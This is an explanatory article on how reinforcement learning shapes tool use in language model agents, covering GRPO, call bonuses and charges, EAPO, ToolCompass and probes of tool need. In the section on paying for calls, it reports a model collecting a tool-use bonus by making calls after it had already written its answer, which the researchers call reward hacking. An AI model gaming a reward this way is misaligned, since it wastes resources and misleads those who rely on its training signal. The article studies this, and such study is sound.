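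After supervised training on one of these sets, each model received 32 GRPO updates on the same 16,384 questions, with a reward only for the final answer. The table shows results on 6,431 test questions before and after reinforcement learning.

| Calls per demonstration | Accuracy with tools available | Accuracy without tools | Rollouts that used a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.34% → 67.67% | 59.65% → 67.66% | 67.72% → 75.04% |
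| 2 or 3 | 47.43% → 67.66% | 62.14% → 70.56% | 58.50% → 20.82% |
| 4 or more | 43.45% → 66.24% | 63.52% → 68.90% | 50.60% → 5.38% |

In the lower two rows, access to tools initially lowered the models' accuracy by 15 and 20 percentage points, and training reduced their tool use, as the rule predicts. However, the accuracy columns don't measure $C$ and $D$ directly, because they compare the same questions with and without access to tools, whereas $C$ and $D$ compare rollouts in which the model chose to use a tool with rollouts in which it did not.

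The top row shows overuse. After training, that model used a tool in three quarters of its rollouts, yet having tools available made a difference of about one question in 6,431. Because the calls did almost no good or harm overall, the outcome reward did little to discourage them.

Hu and colleagues then tested their explanation that the deeper demonstrations contained too little reasoning before each call. That reasoning averaged 623 tokens per call in the one-call set, 302 in the middle set and 161 in the deepest. They selected 320 examples from the deepest set, favoring those with the longest reasoning per call while keeping the mix of tools similar, and repeated them to match the original amount of training.

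After reinforcement learning, accuracy with tools rose from 66.24% to 69.75%. Access to tools now raised accuracy by 1.18 points instead of lowering it by 2.66. But with a random subset matched for source, tool, number of calls and length, accuracy reached 68.39%, so more than half of the gain may have come from other features of the smaller set. Tool use didn't rise everywhere. On one set of chart questions, it fell from 2.2% to 0.6% of rollouts, while accuracy improved.

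### Paying for calls

One response to a collapse in tool use is to reward tool calls directly. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, using the same 7-billion-parameter image model and tools to zoom, rotate, flip and draw. With a reward for accuracy alone, the model often skipped the tools and guessed from the original image. A bonus for using tools, borrowed from an earlier method called DeepEyes, produced more calls, but many were noisy or redundant. The model often wrote its answer before calling any tool, which the researchers interpret as reward hacking. They base this on reading examples and don't report how often it happened.

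A tool call made after the answer can't help the model get the answer right, but the model still gets the bonus for it. Making the bonus small doesn't solve this problem under GRPO, because when all the attempts in a group are right, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the bonus's size. The same happens with a format reward when all the attempts are wrong.

The bonus lowered scores on seven of eleven test sets compared with the accuracy reward alone. One score on high-resolution images fell from 92.2 to 84.3. The largest gain, from 62.6 to 71.1, was on rotated and flipped documents, where the model often needs a tool to turn the page.

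Dong and colleagues got better results by rewarding correct calls, such as zooming in on a known target or turning a page upright, in a separate first stage. The second stage rewarded answers and format. This approach beat the accuracy reward on eight of the eleven sets and lost by at most one point on the rest. It requires training data with known correct uses of each tool, and the extra stage may also have meant more training.

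Their tests of the design suggest that the number of calls alone is a poor guide to performance, since scores rose with more calls in one test and with fewer in another. When they reduced the penalty for zooming in on areas outside the target, calls rose from 2.13 to 3.20 per question on a visual search benchmark and accuracy rose from 42.9% to 46.3%. When they removed upright images from the first stage of the rotation task, calls fell from 6.98 to 4.26 and the score rose from 67.1 to 79.4.

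### A fixed charge

The obvious way to discourage needless calls is to subtract a charge $\kappa$ for each of the $m$ calls in a rollout:

$$r=R-\kappa m$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward. If rollouts with tools make $\bar m$ calls on average, and ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the equation for tool use becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I(1-I)\,(C-D-\kappa\bar m)$$

A search must raise the success rate by enough to cover its charge. Early in training, when the model still writes poor queries, it might succeed 12% of the time with two searches and 10% without any. At a charge of 0.02 per search, the net benefit is 0.12 − 0.10 − 0.04 = −0.02, so training discourages searching. Once the model searches well, the success rates might be 45% and 25%, and the same charge would leave a net benefit of 0.16. But a model that has almost stopped searching produces few rollouts that include searches,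 so it has little data from which to learn that searching can help.

A fixed charge for each search causes a related problem on hard questions. Suppose all four attempts at a question fail, two after three searches each and two after none. The attempts without searches then have the highest reward in the group, and GRPO gives them an advantage of +1 however small the charge is, so the policy learns to search less on questions it can't yet answer. Multiplying the outcome reward by a discount for calls avoids this because every failure still gets a reward of 0. It doesn't solve the early problem if the discount outweighs what the tool adds.

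OTC, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines correctness and efficiency in one reward and works with both PPO and GRPO. According to Chen and colleagues, it encourages models to make fewer unnecessary calls while keeping competitive accuracy. They object that a strong penalty for calls early in training can discourage exploration and leave the policy avoiding tools, and that a uniform penalty can do the same on difficult questions. The calculation above would predict this, but Chen and colleagues don't test it. Their main comparisons don't include OTC or any other method that penalizes calls.

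### A charge that shrinks on hard questions

EAPO (Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization) tries to penalize only the calls the model could have done without. It samples 16 rollouts per question, at least two of them without tools. In those rollouts, the prompt forbids tools and the software blocks any calls the model makes anyway. Success without tools is evidence that the question doesn't need them.

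For rollout $i$ with $c_i$ calls, the efficiency factor is

$$\varepsilon_i=e^{-\beta(c_i-c_{\min})}$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number of calls in any correct rollout of the group and $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. Rollouts without tools always have a factor of 1. The difficulty $d$ is the share of the group that failed, and the adjusted reward is

$$\tilde R_i=\big[d+(1-d)\,\varepsilon_i\big]R_i$$

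If no attempt succeeds with fewer than two searches, $c_{\min}$ is 2 and two searches incur no penalty, even on an easy question. The difficulty term reduces the penalty for calls beyond $c_{\min}$ when most attempts fail.

With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.2, a correct rollout that makes two more calls than the minimum has an $\varepsilon_i$ of $e^{-0.4}$, or 0.67. If 14 of the 16 attempts succeed, $d$ is 0.125 and the reward is 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.67, or 0.71. If only two succeed, $d$ is 0.875 and the reward is 0.96.

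GRPO then uses its baseline to turn these rewards into advantages. Suppose half of the successes in each group use the minimum number of calls and half use two more. In the easy group, the efficient successes have an advantage of +0.80, the wasteful ones −0.12 and the failures −2.39, so training slightly discourages correct answers that used too many calls. In the hard group, the efficient and wasteful successes both have large positive advantages, +2.71 and +2.58, so the per-call penalty has little effect.

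Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 in their main runs, which makes the penalty much stronger. At this setting, the same two extra calls reduce the reward to 0.24 in the easy group and 0.89 in the hard one. They found that a moderate $\beta$ worked best and that very large values could lower accuracy. Different values gave similar results during roughly the first 25 steps, when most attempts still failed and the difficulty term kept the penalty small.

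A lucky guess can cause this scheme to penalize useful searches. Consider a yes-or-no question on which one search always gives the right answer and the two rollouts without tools guess. There is a 75% chance that at least one guess is right, in which case $c_{\min}$ falls to 0 and the scheme penalizes every search as if it were redundant. With $\beta$ at 1, a rollout that searches gets an average reward of about 0.55 and one that guesses gets 0.50, although searching is right twice as often.

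Applied as written, the discount also shrinks the −1 reward given to badly formatted rollouts, so a badly formatted rollout with extra calls scores higher than one without them.

### What EAPO changed

Chen and colleagues trained models to use a search engine and a Python interpreter, after a supervised warm-up on 10,000 examples. The table compares EAPO with GRPO for Qwen2.5 instruct models, with results averaged over four sets of search questions and five sets of mathematics problems.

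| Model | Search F1 | Calls per search question | Mathematics accuracy | Calls per mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 36.3 → 42.9 | 2.54 → 2.01 | 51.7% → 55.0% | 1.13 → 0.97 |
| 7 billion | 46.8 → 51.6 | 2.87 → 2.08 | 60.2% → 63.5% | 0.96 → 0.99 |

The 7-billion-parameter model made 28% fewer calls on search questions and answered them better. Most of its gain in F1 came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where F1 rose from 45.0 to 58.6. On HotpotQA, F1 was almost unchanged (54.4 and 54.1), while calls fell from 2.62 to 1.99.

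On mathematics, the larger model's calls did not fall, even though EAPO is meant to stop models from running Python for simple arithmetic. Before EAPO training, the model got 90.2% right without tools on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After training, it got 92.0% right but still made 1.01 calls per problem.

One possible reason is that nearly all rollouts with tools made exactly one call, so the penalty for each call barely distinguished among them. It mainly separated them from the two rollouts without tools, which the model wrote under a prompt that forbade calls. If the update keeps that prompt in the context, it mainly trains the model to answer without tools when told to. The published objective also excludes the text of queries and code from the update, so the penalty can discourage a call only by changing the reasoning around it.

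EAPO also weights some tokens more heavily according to the model's confidence, so not all of the accuracy gain comes from the charge. Without the adjusted reward, the 7-billion-parameter model made 3.49 calls per HotpotQA question and scored 51.2, compared with 1.99 calls and 54.1 for the full method. The adjusted reward therefore reduced searching in this setting. But no run kept the charge while removing the difficulty term, so the main idea, that a charge should shrink on hard questions, has not been tested against a uniform charge.

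The choice of algorithm can affect the number of tool calls as much as a penalty for each call does. The same model trained with Reinforce++, another policy-gradient method, made only 2.03 calls per search question without any penalty, though its F1 was lower, at 44.9.

### Trial calls with unfamiliar tools

Some failed calls are useful because the error message teaches the agent how a new tool works. Fang and colleagues argue that training should guide such trial calls instead of suppressing them. Their evidence against suppression, described earlier, comes from rewards for individual turns, not from a charge for each call, though such a charge would also discourage failed trials.

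In a model trained with GRPO, the internal representations of calls to the same app were similar even when the calls did different things. The representations of searching for products on Amazon and searching for songs on Spotify were far apart, although the two operations are much the same. The agent therefore tried unrelated tools in an unfamiliar app before it found a useful one.

ToolCompass, their method, adds a loss that groups calls by function. During training, a small network converts the model's internal state at the end of each call into a vector $z$ of length 1. Each function $k$, such as "search", has a typical direction $\mu_k$, which the software updates as training proceeds. For a call with function $c$, the main part of the loss is

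$$-\log\frac{e^{\mu_c\cdot z/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mu_k\cdot z/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how tightly each group clusters. The loss is small when the call points in the direction of its own function and away from the others. A second term pushes the groups further apart. The designer has to label the function of each training tool, but the method needs no example solutions, and the small network isn't needed after training.

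On AppWorld, adding this loss to GRPO had the following effect on success rates:

| Model | Familiar tools | Unfamiliar tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 58.33% → 70.63% | 56.83% → 64.75% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 70.83% → 78.17% | 61.15% → 70.02% |

Fang and colleagues also report shorter rollouts and fewer trials of unrelated tools, so a method can reduce wasted calls without penalizing each call. The method was built for unfamiliar apps that share many functions with familiar ones, as the apps in this test did, so a tool that does something entirely new would be a harder test.

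### Whether the model can tell that it needs a tool

A penalty for each call can teach a model to use tools selectively only if the model has some internal signal that distinguishes questions that need a tool from those that don't. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, looked for such a signal without reinforcement learning. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 kinds of task, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, and a hard one about an invented place that only the tool has information on. This range is useful because, as Chen and colleagues note, existing benchmarks consist mostly of hard problems and so reveal little about overuse.

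By default, the models called tools far too often. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues then told the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly. For each call per task this saved, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 31.5 on hard ones, averaged over six models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. A uniform penalty for each call during training could reduce accuracy in a similar way, though the effect of a prompt is only a rough guide to the effect of training.

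For the main experiment, the researchers had each model answer without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the answer was wrong. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict this label from the model's internal state just before it began to respond. Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the probe ranks the task that needs a tool higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

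The probe ranked 83% or more of such pairs correctly within each level of difficulty, so it detects more than the broad level of the task, which large numbers or invented names could have revealed. It may still rely partly on the type of task.

Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's response, stating either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points per saved call on easy tasks and 3.4 on hard ones, far less than with the prompt. Supervised training on up to 6,000 examples did not consistently reduce calls, so ordinary training may not make use of information the model already has. Reinforcement learning with a selective charge might, but they didn't test that.

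### Charges, limits and real prices

A penalty for each tool call sets how much another call must improve the result to be worth making, but a policy trained with one may still make fifty calls on a difficult task. A limit caps the number of calls in any rollout. It doesn't discourage needless calls below that number, so a policy trained under a limit of fifty may make ten of them on every easy task.

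| | Tool-call limit | Tool-call charge |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Maximum cost of one rollout | Benefit required from each call |
| What it leaves uncontrolled | Wasted calls below the limit | Length of rare, difficult rollouts |
| Typical failure | Cuts off work that needs more calls | Teaches the model to avoid tools |
| How to change it after training | Change a setting, though the policy may not adapt | Train the model again |

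When calls cost money, the deployer can work out what the charge should be. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, define the payoff of a set of tools as the value of the result minus $\lambda$ times the total cost, where $\lambda$ converts cost into units of task value. If the choice is between stopping now and adding one more tool, adding it pays when

$$\frac{\Delta V}{c}\ge\lambda$$

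where $\Delta V$ is the expected gain in value and $c$ is the tool's cost. If a right answer is worth a dollar and a search costs one cent, the search is worth making when it raises the chance of success by at least one percentage point. At ten cents, it has to add ten points.

The best choice of tool also depends on price. Suppose a paid database would raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points for 20 cents, and a web search would raise it by 20 points for 2 cents. The database would help more, but the search would add 10 points for each cent spent, compared with 1.5 for the database. Charging the same amount for every call would not reflect this difference.

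Feng and colleagues apply their rule before the agent starts, by choosing how many tools from a ranked list to make available. In a test on retail customer service, this reduced the number of available tools from 7 to 4.4 with comparable success. Their method needs no change to the language model, so a deployer can adapt the method when prices change. But it doesn't determine how many times the agent should call a tool it already has.

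The charges used in training can be far from real prices. With EAPO's $\beta$ of 1, one extra call on a question that 14 of 16 attempts get right reduces the reward from 1 to 0.45. If a right answer is worth a dollar, this amounts to charging 55 cents for a search. Such a charge may help to break a habit of overusing tools, but a policy that weighed each search against it would skip searches that are well worth their real price.

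GRPO can distort the effect of a charge even when the charge matches the actual cost of a call. If all four attempts are right and two make one extra search each, a charge of 0.01 produces advantages of +1 and −1, as large as those between right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be +0.005 and −0.005, in proportion to the charge. A deployer who wants the policy to weigh calls at their actual cost should therefore omit the division, or check on harder questions that the policy still makes the searches it needs. A generous limit on calls is still useful alongside the charge, because one agent stuck in a loop can spend more than the charge saves elsewhere.
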